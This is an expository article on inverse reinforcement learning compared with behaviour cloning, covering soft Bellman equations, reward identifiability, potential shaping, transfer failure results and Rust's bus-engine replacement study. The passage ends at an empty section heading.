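# Recovering the reward in inverse reinforcement learning, compared with imitating the expert's policy

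## Two ways to learn from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an expert was trying to achieve from how the expert behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each pair of state and action, and a program learns by trial and error to accumulate as much reward as it can. The reward function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw). Nobody has a satisfactory one for driving or clearing a table, but plenty of people can do these tasks while a computer records them. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had been working on a very similar problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of both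 fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

A program can instead copy the expert by learning to predict the expert's action in each situation and then taking the predicted action, without inferring what the expert wants. Copying takes less effort than recovering the reward and often works well. What advantage does recovering the reward offer, and how accurate does the recovered reward have to be to offer it?

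### The decision problem

Both approaches usually model the task as a Markov decision process. For a driver heading to an address, the states are the junctions where the car might be, and the actions are the turns available at each one. The dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the car arrives at junction s′ after the driver takes action a at junction s. A turn usually leads where the map shows, but a barrier or a missed exit can send the car elsewhere. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The reward r(s, a) might be minus the minutes spent on the next stretch of road, minus a penalty for any toll. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps in the future by βᵗ, so later rewards count for less.

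A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a junction to the values of the junctions that follow it:

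$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

### Why the expert has to be noisy

Rawat and Rust point out that, under this equation, each state has one best action unless two actions tie exactly, so an agent that solves the problem perfectly does the same thing every time it reaches the same state. But a real driver may take the ring road on Monday and the high street on Tuesday, from the same junction to the same address. The strict model gives this behaviour probability zero unless the reward makes the two routes exactly equal, as a reward of zero everywhere does.

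Ng and Russell's original formulation assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Most later work assumes that the expert usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The standard way to model this is to have the expert maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy at a state is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model.

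The mathematics is short. Suppose that at one state the actions have values x(a), and the agent chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)x(a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero gives x(a) − log q(a) = constant, so q(a) is proportional to exp x(a). Substituting that back shows that the maximum itself equals log Σ exp x(a). This "log-sum-exp" takes the place of the hard maximum in the Bellman equation, and the result is the soft Bellman equation:

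$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$$

Q is the soft Q-function, the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. The soft-optimal policy follows from it directly:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

Say the ring road has a soft Q-value of −20 and the high street −21, in minutes. The driver then takes the ring road about 73% of the time. A gap of three minutes raises that to about 95%. Unlike in the strict model, the scale of the reward therefore affects the driver's behavior, and doubling every reward makes the driver more consistent. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, because applying its right-hand side to a guess multiplies the largest error by at most β.

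Economists derive the same formula by assuming that the driver is fully rational but has reasons the analyst cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off. They model these reasons as random shocks to the appeal of each action. Kang shows that if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the policy and the soft Bellman equation are identical to those of the entropy model with a bonus of weight one. No number of recorded trips can therefore distinguish the two models. They might still call for different uses of the result, since a navigation program should presumably correct a driver's mistakes but not a detour to drop off a parcel.

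The soft Bellman equation also shows how a policy differs from a reward. The reward r(s, a) is a separate term, while the second term contains the dynamics. When the council closes a bridge, the second term changes for the junctions from which a driver might have headed that way, so the policy there changes too. The reward stays the same if the driver's tastes do. A policy learned before the closure depends on the old road network, and that dependence can't be removed using the policy alone.

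### What each method takes in and gives back

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to a list of states and the action the expert chose in each. It needs no reward or model of the dynamics, and it does not assume that the expert is pursuing a goal. Its best-known weakness is that the data cover only the states that experts visit. A careful driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so the data contain few examples of getting back onto the road, and a cloned policy that makes a small error can end up in states where it has not learned what to do.

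IRL takes the same records and, in most versions, a model of the dynamics or a simulator as well. It returns a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Anyone who wants a policy must then compute one from that reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the whole sequence as learning a reward from a finite set of expert trajectories, then running reinforcement learning on that reward to train an agent. Ramachandran and Amir, who proposed a Bayesian form of IRL in 2007, gave two separate motives for IRL: learning a policy from an expert, and learning the reward for its own sake, as when a researcher wants to know someone's preferences. Cloning cannot serve the second purpose, however well it predicts, because it recovers no reward. For that reason, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research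 on how people choose routes and activities, warns against using cloning to estimate how much a change in the transport system would benefit travellers.

Many methods, including some called IRL, fall between the two. They build something like a reward during training but deliver only a policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give an algorithm that searches for a reward, but they guarantee only that the resulting policy performs close to the expert's, even if the search never finds the true reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes, tolls and awkward turns, with unknown weights. If the learner's trips have the same average discounted total of each feature as the expert's trips, the learner earns the same expected reward as the expert whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find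 them. The guarantee holds only for the road network on which the totals match, so it no longer applies if, for example, a bridge closes.

Other methods in the middle ground train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and reward the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator's output guides training and has no intended use afterwards. A variant called adversarial IRL gives the discriminator a special structure so that training also produces a reusable reward. This comparison classifies methods by what they produce, so a method that produces a policy but no reward meant for reuse is imitation-only, even if it computes a reward-like number during training.

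### The argument for the reward

Ng and Russell wrote that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to IRL, quotes the line and explains that in practice, once someone has the right reward, standard reinforcement learning can find the policy. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) call Ng and Russell's claim a presupposition, which seems right, since it is an assumption and not a finding.

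Driving makes the assumption look plausible. A city with 10,000 junctions, any of which could be the destination, has 100 million pairs of position and destination, and a complete policy needs an instruction for each pair. A reward that penalizes each minute, toll and awkward turn needs only three numbers. Those numbers still apply after a road closure, and another car could use them in another town.

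Not every task has such a description. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some combinations of environment and task, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the task. For example, no such reward can express "Go home by a different road from yesterday's" unless the state records which road was taken yesterday. So the sentence from 2000 cannot be true of all tasks. Whether it is true of the tasks people care about is an empirical question, which is easier to examine if the sentence is split into three claims.

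One reason to recover the reward is that it supports counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what the expert would do under dynamics, prices or tasks that nobody has observed. The analyst keeps the reward, changes the price or the map, and solves the soft Bellman equation again to get the new behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied little, so past data gave almost no basis for extrapolating the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead used car owners' choices under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results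 come from a model, so they illustrate the claim but don't confirm it. Rawat and Rust also acknowledge that where a policy has varied enough in the past, a purely descriptive model can include it as an input and make some counterfactual predictions too. The claimed advantage of recovering the reward is therefore limited to changes without a close precedent, and a case in which a descriptive model predicted such a change equally well would be evidence against it.

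Another claim is that a reward transfers, meaning that an agent can optimise it in an environment other than the expert's and do well there. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) test this by performance rather than prediction. They let an agent optimise the learned reward under the new dynamics, score the resulting policy by the expert's true reward, and subtract that score from the best possible one. The shortfall is zero if the transfer is perfect. They say that a reward can transfer "in principle", but one learned under a single set of dynamics transfers only to new environments that depend on the parts of it that the expert's behaviour revealed. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that a planner can reuse a learned preference for safe roads when the destination changes, but only if the preference is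 stable and not a by-product of one city's congestion or of faulty sensors.

The remaining claim is that an inaccurate reward loses both advantages. Here, an accurate reward is one that leads to the right behaviour in the new situation. It doesn't have to get every number right, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. A reward can fit the old situation perfectly and still be inaccurate in this sense. Suppose a program gives one point for every road that the driver used. Maximising the points reproduces the recorded trips, but it also sends the car down the old roads when the address is new. *BC-IRL* (2023) raises this concern about the usual entropy-based objective, where high reward on the demonstrated states may be enough to recover the expert's behaviour without capturing the goal of the task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement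 Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, robust transfer can't be guaranteed even when the new dynamics are very close to the old or the discount factor changes only slightly. This result covers the worst case and doesn't show how often, or by how much, a learned reward goes wrong in practice.

### Solving the problem again for every guess

IRL involves searching for a reward. Evaluating each candidate requires working out what behaviour it would produce, and this step takes most of the computing time.

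In a nested loop, an outer procedure sets a candidate reward and an inner procedure fully or nearly solves the control problem for that reward. The outer procedure then compares the resulting policy with the expert's behaviour and adjusts the reward, and the inner procedure has to run again. The basic algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's primer has this form.

Rawat and Rust count on the order of |A||S|² steps for one sweep of the Bellman equation, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 4 actions and 10,000 states, that is 400 million steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 690 sweeps, or about 275 billion steps, for each candidate reward. A real road network needs far fewer steps, because each junction leads to only a handful of others. A robot arm may well need more, since a grid with N points for each of d continuous quantities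 has N to the power d states.

A single loop makes one quick improvement to the policy under the current reward, then adjusts the reward without first finding the optimal policy for it. This relies on the policy and the reward converging together. If one sweep per adjustment were enough, the 690 sweeps above would fall to one, though the search might then need many more adjustments.

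## A three-state problem in which copying fails and so does a wrong reward

A three-state problem, small enough to solve by hand, shows how a recovered reward can fail in the same way as a copied policy. A driver at junction S can take action a to street X, which has a reward of 2, or action b to street Y, which has a reward of 0. The trip ends on either street. There is no discounting (β = 1), and the entropy bonus has weight 1.

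X and Y offer no further choice, so the soft Q-function at S equals the remaining reward, which is 2 for action a and 0 for action b. A soft-optimal driver therefore takes a with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.881 and b with probability 0.119. The average trip earns 2 × 0.881 = 1.762.

Now the council rebuilds the junction so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. The driver's tastes stay the same. Suppose three learners watched the driver before the rebuilding for long enough to measure the 0.881 exactly. Each now has to drive the new layout and is scored by its average true reward per trip.

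A learner that cloned the driver's policy still takes action a with probability 0.881, which now leads to Y, so the clone reaches X on only 11.9% of trips and earns 0.238.

A learner that recovered the true reward solves the soft Bellman equation again for the new layout. The soft Q-values are now 0 for a and 2 for b, so it takes b with probability 0.881, just as the driver would, and earns 1.762.

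The remaining learner also used IRL, but it inferred a rival reward of 2 for taking action a at S and 0 for everything else. On the old layout, this reward gives soft Q-values of 2 and 0 at S, just as the true reward does, so it fits the driver's trips equally well. On the new layout it still gives 2 and 0, because it depends on the action, not the street. The learner therefore takes a with probability 0.881 and earns 0.238, the same as the clone.

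IRL with a wrong reward can even do worse than plain copying. If good results matter more than resembling the driver, the learner would drop the entropy bonus and always take the highest-value action. This raises the average to 2 with the true reward but lowers it to 0 with the rival reward, because the learner then never reaches X.

The rival reward is plausible. Suppose a is a left turn. Under the true reward, the driver turns left because the bakery is on that side, while under the rival, the driver just likes turning left. If the driver did just like turning left, the clone would predict the trips on the new layout perfectly. The rival is wrong only because the example stipulates what the driver wants, which can't be inferred from the recorded trips.

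### One equation for four rewards

A soft-optimal policy reveals differences between soft Q-values, because the logarithm of the ratio of two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. S is the only state with a choice, so the old layout yields a single equation:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid S)}{\pi(b\mid S)}=\big[r(S,a)+r(X)\big]-\big[r(S,b)+r(Y)\big]=2$$

The equation contains four unknown rewards, so we can choose any values for three of them and solve for the fourth. Recording more trips would measure the 2 on the right more precisely, but it wouldn't add an equation. A driver who never made mistakes would reveal even less, because always taking a shows only that the first bracket is at least as large as the second.

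On the old layout, the preference is d + h, where d = r(S,a) − r(S,b) comes from the action and h = r(X) − r(Y) comes from the street. The old data give d + h = 2 but don't limit d. The rebuilding swaps X and Y in the equation, so behaviour on the new layout depends on d − h, which equals 2d − 2. Every row below fits the old data perfectly.

| Reward | d | h | Chance of a, old layout | Chance of a, new layout | Average true reward, new layout |
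|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.762 |
| Half on the action, half on the street | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Rival reward | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.238 |
| Penalty on a, inflated value for X | −3 | 5 | 0.881 | 0.0003 | 1.999 |

The last row shows why prediction and performance need separate tests. The learner's reward is wrong, but it makes the learner avoid *a* so consistently that it earns more than the soft-optimal driver would. The learner is still a poor prediction of the driver, who would take *a* on about one trip in eight.

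Cao, Cohen and Szpruch did the same count in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) for any problem with n states and k actions in each. The reward has n × k unknown values. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n values free, one per state. The three-state problem has four unknowns and one equation, so it also has one free value per state.

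They also give a formula for every reward that fits. Pick any number v(s) for each state. With an entropy weight of 1, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value function, meaning the log-sum-exp of the soft Q-values in each state:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

In the example, log 0.881 is −0.127 and log 0.119 is −2.127. Setting v(S) = 2.127, v(X) = 2 and v(Y) = 0 recovers the true reward. Changing only v(X) to 0 gives the rival reward.

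If v is zero everywhere in the formula, the reward is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the policy. Anyone can therefore turn a cloned policy into a reward that explains the data perfectly, without learning anything about what the expert wants. The rival reward is this log-policy reward with 2.127 added to both actions at S, so it does exactly as badly as the clone. Cao and colleagues remark that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly treat v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the expert considers only the immediate reward.

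Economists often choose among the possible rewards by convention, setting the reward of one "anchor" action in each state to zero. Kang describes this as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it can represent any behaviour on the old layout. But if the anchors are action b at S and the only available action at X and at Y, the single equation gives r(S,a) = 2, which is the rival reward. The convention is safe for predictions on a new layout only if the true rewards of the anchor actions are zero.

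### Potential shaping

The rival reward comes from the true one in two steps, each of which looks harmless. The first is potential shaping. Choose a potential Φ(s), any number for each state, with zero for the end of the trip. Then add the discounted potential of the next state to the reward for each move and subtract the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

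Here, R is a function of the next state s′ as well as the state and action.

In the three-state problem, let Φ(X) = 2 and let Φ be zero elsewhere. Shaping raises the reward for moving from S to X from 0 to 2 and lowers the reward for finishing the trip at X from 2 to 2 − 2 = 0. The driver receives the reward one step earlier, and the total for a trip through X is still 2.

The same cancellation happens on any trip. The shaping adds reward on arrival at a state and subtracts reward on departure, and the two amounts are equal once discounted to the start of the trip. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same for every action the driver might take. Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

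Kang gives a short proof for soft-optimal policies, which starts by subtracting Φ(s) from the soft Q-value of every action in each state s. The new values solve the soft Bellman equation for the shaped reward, because subtracting a constant from all the Q-values in a state lowers their log-sum-exp by the same constant, which cancels the potential that shaping adds for entering that state. The action probabilities stay the same because all the Q-values in a state shift equally. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice.

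Shaping alone doesn't worsen the learner's behavior after the rebuilding. The shaped reward is 2 for arriving at X, whichever action led there. On the new layout b leads to X, so b now gets the 2, and the learner behaves exactly as it would with the true reward.

### Averaging over the next state

The problem comes from the second step, which rewrites the shaped reward as a function of only the state and action, usually by averaging over the next states the action might lead to. This makes the reward depend on the old road layout, in which a always leads to X and b always leads to Y. The average is therefore 2 for a and 0 for b. The result is the rival reward, which gives 2 for action a at S and 0 for everything else.

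| Move | Shaped reward | Rival reward | Occurs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| a from S to X | 2 | 2 | old layout |
| b from S to Y | 0 | 0 | old layout |
| a from S to Y | 0 | 2 | new layout |
| b from S to X | 2 | 0 | new layout |

The two rewards agree on every move that the old layout allows and disagree on every move that the new one allows.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave this second ambiguity the name S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution under dynamics p if they have the same average over next states for every state and action:

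$$\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

A reward can therefore change freely on moves that never happen. It can also change on other moves, as long as an increase for one next state balances a decrease for another. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or both turn one into the other.

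The definition depends on p, so two rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics can be opposites under another. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way, and the edges of the grid wrap round.

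Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends a column to the right and −1 for any that ends a column to the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for the action "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down", so they produce identical behaviour. Once the ice melts and the agent always moves straight, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second. An observer can't tell the two apart from the slippery grid, even though the agent made all of these moves there many times, because the observer sees where the agent lands but not the reward for each landing.

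### Why no method can guarantee transfer

Skalse and Abate generalise these examples in their Theorem 52. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the discount factor is strictly between 0 and 1. Rewards may depend on the next state. The observer knows the expert's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, and uses a model of the expert under which S′-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged. Soft-optimal and strictly optimal experts both satisfy this condition.

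Under these conditions, for any true reward and any change in the dynamics, there is another reward that produces the same behaviour under the old dynamics but has different optimal policies under the new ones. This holds even if the dynamics change for only one action in one state, however slightly. Therefore, no method that relies on the expert's behaviour alone can guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies after the change. If the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, the ambiguity is harmless for a soft-optimal expert, because all the rewards that fit the data rank every policy in the same order.

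The proof solves two linear equations, one for the average change in reward under the old probabilities and one for the average change under the new ones. Suppose that action a used to lead to X on 90% of trips and to Y on the other 10%, and that after some minor roadworks the figures are 89% and 11%. The adversary adds 50 to the reward for reaching X by action a and subtracts 450 from the reward for reaching Y by action a. Under the old figures the average change is 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 450 = 0, so the driver's behaviour does not reveal it. Under the new figures the average change is 44.5 − 49.5 = −5, which more than outweighs the 2 that X is worth. Whenever the two probability distributions differ, the equations have a solution for any average change the adversary chooses under the new figures.

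Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement with a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A companion theorem shows that, for any expert policy, two rewards can both explain the policy and still have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 under the new dynamics.

The problem is probably less serious than it sounds when the dynamics change only slightly. The roadworks example needed a penalty of 450 in a problem where the true stakes were 2, and a smaller change in the dynamics would need a larger penalty. If an analyst could rule out any reward above 10 or below −10, the same roadworks could shift the average reward of one action by at most 0.2. This would limit the loss at each step but wouldn't restore the guarantee, since 0.2 can still reverse a close decision and small errors can add up over a long trip.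 At the swapped junction, however, the dynamics change completely, and a reward no larger than the true one is enough to cause the failure.

One might hope to avoid the problem by refusing to let the reward depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues, who proved an earlier version of the transfer result, acknowledge that it relies on this dependence. If rewards depend only on the state and action, no two different rewards have the same average everywhere, and S′-redistribution on its own disappears. Skalse and Abate confirm that Theorem 52 then no longer applies. But they also point out that shaping followed by averaging still produces valid state-action rewards:

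$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The rival reward and the true reward both depend only on the state and action, yet they lead to opposite behaviour on the new layout. The general theorem no longer applies when rewards are restricted to this form, but the failure can still occur.

A more promising reply is that real learners favour some rewards that fit over others. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the true reward is likely to be simple or sparse (zero almost everywhere), a learner that favours such rewards may be likely to find it, though this isn't guaranteed. This seems reasonable in general, but it wouldn't help at the junction, where the true reward and the rival each have a single non-zero entry. Choosing between them requires other information, such as the assumption that reward depends only on the state, or the behaviour of a second expert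 under different dynamics. All of this assumes that the model of the expert is correct, and an incorrect one adds further errors.

### A changed discount factor

Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any change in the dynamics, but it can alter them if the discount factor changes. Shaping adds an amount on arrival at a state and subtracts an amount on departure one step later, and the two cancel only at the discount factor the shaping was designed for.

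In the old layout, if the discount factor is 0.9 and the driver collects the reward at X one step after leaving S, X is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 seen from S. Shaping the reward with Φ(X) = −100 adds a reward of −90 for arriving at X and raises the reward collected there from 2 to 102. The total seen from S is −90 + 0.9 × 102, which is still 1.8, so we can't tell the shaped reward from the original by watching the driver. If a learner optimises the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.8, X appears to be worth −90 + 0.8 × 102 = −8.4, so the learner avoids it, even though its true worth at that discount factor is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

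Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. If actions never did, the agent would never have to weigh a small reward now against a larger one later, and the discount factor would not affect the best policy. The result holds for any model of the expert in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including the soft-optimal and strictly optimal models. Here too, the disagreement can be arbitrarily close to the maximum distance of 1.

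This time, writing the reward as a function of the next state does not prevent the failure, which can happen even if the roads stay the same. An engineer already faces this problem when training a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 on a reward inferred from a person whose actual discount factor was 0.95.

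## Bus engines and the prediction of a price change

Economists were inferring rewards from behaviour more than a decade before computer scientists named the problem. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when a bus needed a new engine. Work on maintenance usually starts from known costs and derives the best replacement strategy. Rust called his task the "inverse" problem because he started from Zurcher's decisions and inferred the costs.

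Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with a monthly odometer reading for each. Rust estimated his model on the 104 most recently purchased buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly decisions. Across the whole fleet, engines lasted about five years and a little over 200,000 miles on average, but Zurcher replaced one after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300.

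In the records, the newer GMC buses had their engines replaced about 57,600 miles sooner than the buses bought in 1975, even though each replacement cost more ($9,499 compared with $7,513).

### States, actions and costs

The state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month Zurcher either keeps the engine or replaces it. If he keeps it, the bus moves up by zero, one or two bands, with probabilities of about 39%, 60% and 1% for the 1975 buses. If he replaces it, the mileage goes back to zero before the month's driving. Rust could estimate the probabilities from the odometer readings alone.

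The reward is minus the month's cost:

$$r(x,\text{keep})=-c(x),\qquad r(x,\text{replace})=-RC-c(0)$$

Here x is the mileage band, RC is the cost of replacing an engine, and c(x) covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down. Rust tried several forms for c, and one of the two he preferred was linear, c(x) = 0.001θx. That leaves two unknowns, RC and θ.

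With nothing else in the model, the best strategy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements ranged from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things the records left out, and represented them by adding a random shock to the payoff of each action every month. A large negative shock to "keep" might represent a failed component, and one to "replace" might represent a month when every service bay was full. Rust objected to the simpler fix of adding random error to the mileage rule, because the agent would then depart at random from the strategy that the model assumes he follows.

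To keep the problem solvable, Rust also assumed that this month's shocks carry no information about next month's once the mileage is known. He called this a strong assumption and tested it. The test did not reject it for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15) but did for the newer ones (p = 0.004), perhaps because the newer group mixed different kinds of bus.

### Why the shocks give the soft Bellman equation

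Rust drew the shocks from a Gumbel distribution, the choice that makes the economists' model match the entropy model. A short calculation shows why. Write Q(x, a) for the value of action a before its shock. Zurcher takes the action with the larger Q(x, a) + ε(a). A Gumbel shock with mean zero and unit scale falls below z with probability exp(−e^−(z+γ)), where γ ≈ 0.577. Since the shocks are independent, the probability that both options fall below z is the product of two such terms:

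$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\,[Q(x,a)+\varepsilon_a]\le z\Big)=\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(z+\gamma-Q(x,a))}\big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(z+\gamma-V(x))}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad V(x)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is the distribution of a single shock shifted up by V(x). The better option is therefore worth V(x) on average, which is the log-sum-exp of the soft Bellman equation. By a similar calculation, the probability that action a is the better one is exp Q(x, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over both actions, which is the soft-optimal policy.

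These are the same two formulas as for an agent with an entropy bonus. Kang adds that if the shocks have a nonzero mean, every Q-value shifts by the same constant and the choices don't change.

### The nested fixed-point algorithm

Rust looked for the values of RC and θ that make Zurcher's recorded choices most probable, using a procedure that he named the nested fixed-point algorithm:

1. Start with a guess for RC and θ.
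2. In the inner loop, solve the soft Bellman equation for those costs.
3. Convert the resulting Q-values into a probability of replacement at each mileage.
4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the choices Zurcher actually made. This sum is the log-likelihood.
5. In the outer loop, move RC and θ in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, then go back to step 2. Stop when no small change raises it further.

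With Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, plain sweeps of the Bellman equation in the inner loop would have needed about 69,000 repetitions to cut the error a thousandfold. Rust instead used Newton's method, which replaces the equation with a linear approximation around the current guess, solves the resulting 90 linear equations, and repeats from the improved guess. Two rounds were enough to reduce the error to about 10⁻¹⁶. The same calculation gives the derivatives that the outer loop needs to find its uphill direction.

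The inner loop, which solves the Bellman equation, took about 60 seconds on an IBM PC. This was a quarter of the total time, and computing the likelihood and its derivatives for about 16,000 monthly records took the other 180 seconds.

### What the costs turned out to be

Costs in the model are in units of the shocks. Rust converted them into dollars by matching the estimated RC to the actual cost of a replacement.

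| | Newer buses, discount factor 0.9999 | 1975 buses, discount factor 0.9999 | 1975 buses, discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated RC | 11.73 | 10.08 | 7.64 |
| Estimated θ | 4.83 | 2.29 | 71.51 |
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 | $7,513 |
| Value of one unit | $810 | $746 | $984 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 | $70.36 |

(The dollar figures in the last two rows follow from the rows above them. Rust printed $3.75 and $1.70 for the forward-looking models, so his figure for the newer buses is slightly lower than his own estimates imply.)

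These estimates explain the odd pattern in the records. Zurcher seems to have believed that running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses, which made it worthwhile to replace their engines early despite the higher price. A cloned policy would have reproduced the early replacements without explaining them. The estimates are rough, though, with standard errors of 1.79 on the 4.83 and 0.64 on the 2.29.

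The last column describes a Zurcher who ignores the future and weighs the price of an engine only against this month's costs. This model fits slightly worse. The difference is highly significant on all 104 buses, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold on the 1975 buses alone (p = 0.053). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected some discrepancies in how Rust and later users had processed the data, and found that the estimates changed modestly and these p-values barely changed.

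Even the significant result depends on the straight-line cost function. When Rust let c take any shape, a discount factor of 0 fitted the records exactly as well as one of 0.9999. More generally, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards without restrictions on preferences, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts.

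Rust ruled out the short-sighted model for other reasons. It implies that a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs over $4,200 a month more to run than one with a new engine, which he considered implausible. He also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage and asked which described him best. Zurcher picked the curves that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. The forward-looking model with straight-line costs gives such a curve, whereas the short-sighted model's curve keeps climbing, to more than 20% at 450,000 miles.

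### Replacements at a price nobody had paid

Rust then used the recovered costs to predict how many engines the company would replace at other prices. Suppose the parts for a 1975 bus double in price from $4,343 to $8,686 while labour stays at $3,170. The cost of a replacement rises from $7,513 to $11,856, or from 10.08 to 15.90 in the model's units. The analyst changes 10.08 to 15.90, keeps θ and the mileage probabilities fixed, and solves the soft Bellman equation again. Under the new policy, Zurcher replaces the engine in some long-run share of months, and twelve times that share is the expected number of engines per bus per year. Repeating this for a range of prices gives a demand curve.

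A policy fitted to the same records gives the probability of replacement at each mileage. It has no input for the price, so it predicts the same number of replacements at any price. Adding the price as an input wouldn't help, since engine prices had hardly varied. Rust pointed out that the data for a regression of replacements on price would all be bunched around one point, and many different demand curves could pass through that point.

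Rust's method gets its information from mileage, which did vary. Each month that Zurcher kept a worn engine is evidence of how much extra running cost he would accept to postpone a $7,513 expense. The model uses that trade-off to predict how he would respond to a different price, assuming he would weigh the two costs the same way if the bill were $11,856.

Rust did not test the demand curve against an actual change in price. He compared the model's long-run behaviour with the records for the 1975 buses, where it predicted replacement at 287,892 miles on average and the true figure was 257,336. For these buses, the forward-looking and short-sighted models agree at the actual price, but the short-sighted model predicts more replacements at lower prices and fewer at higher ones. The two models fit the records for these buses almost equally well, so the choice between their demand curves rests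 largely on Rust's judgement about plausible running costs and on what Zurcher told him.

### The normalisation

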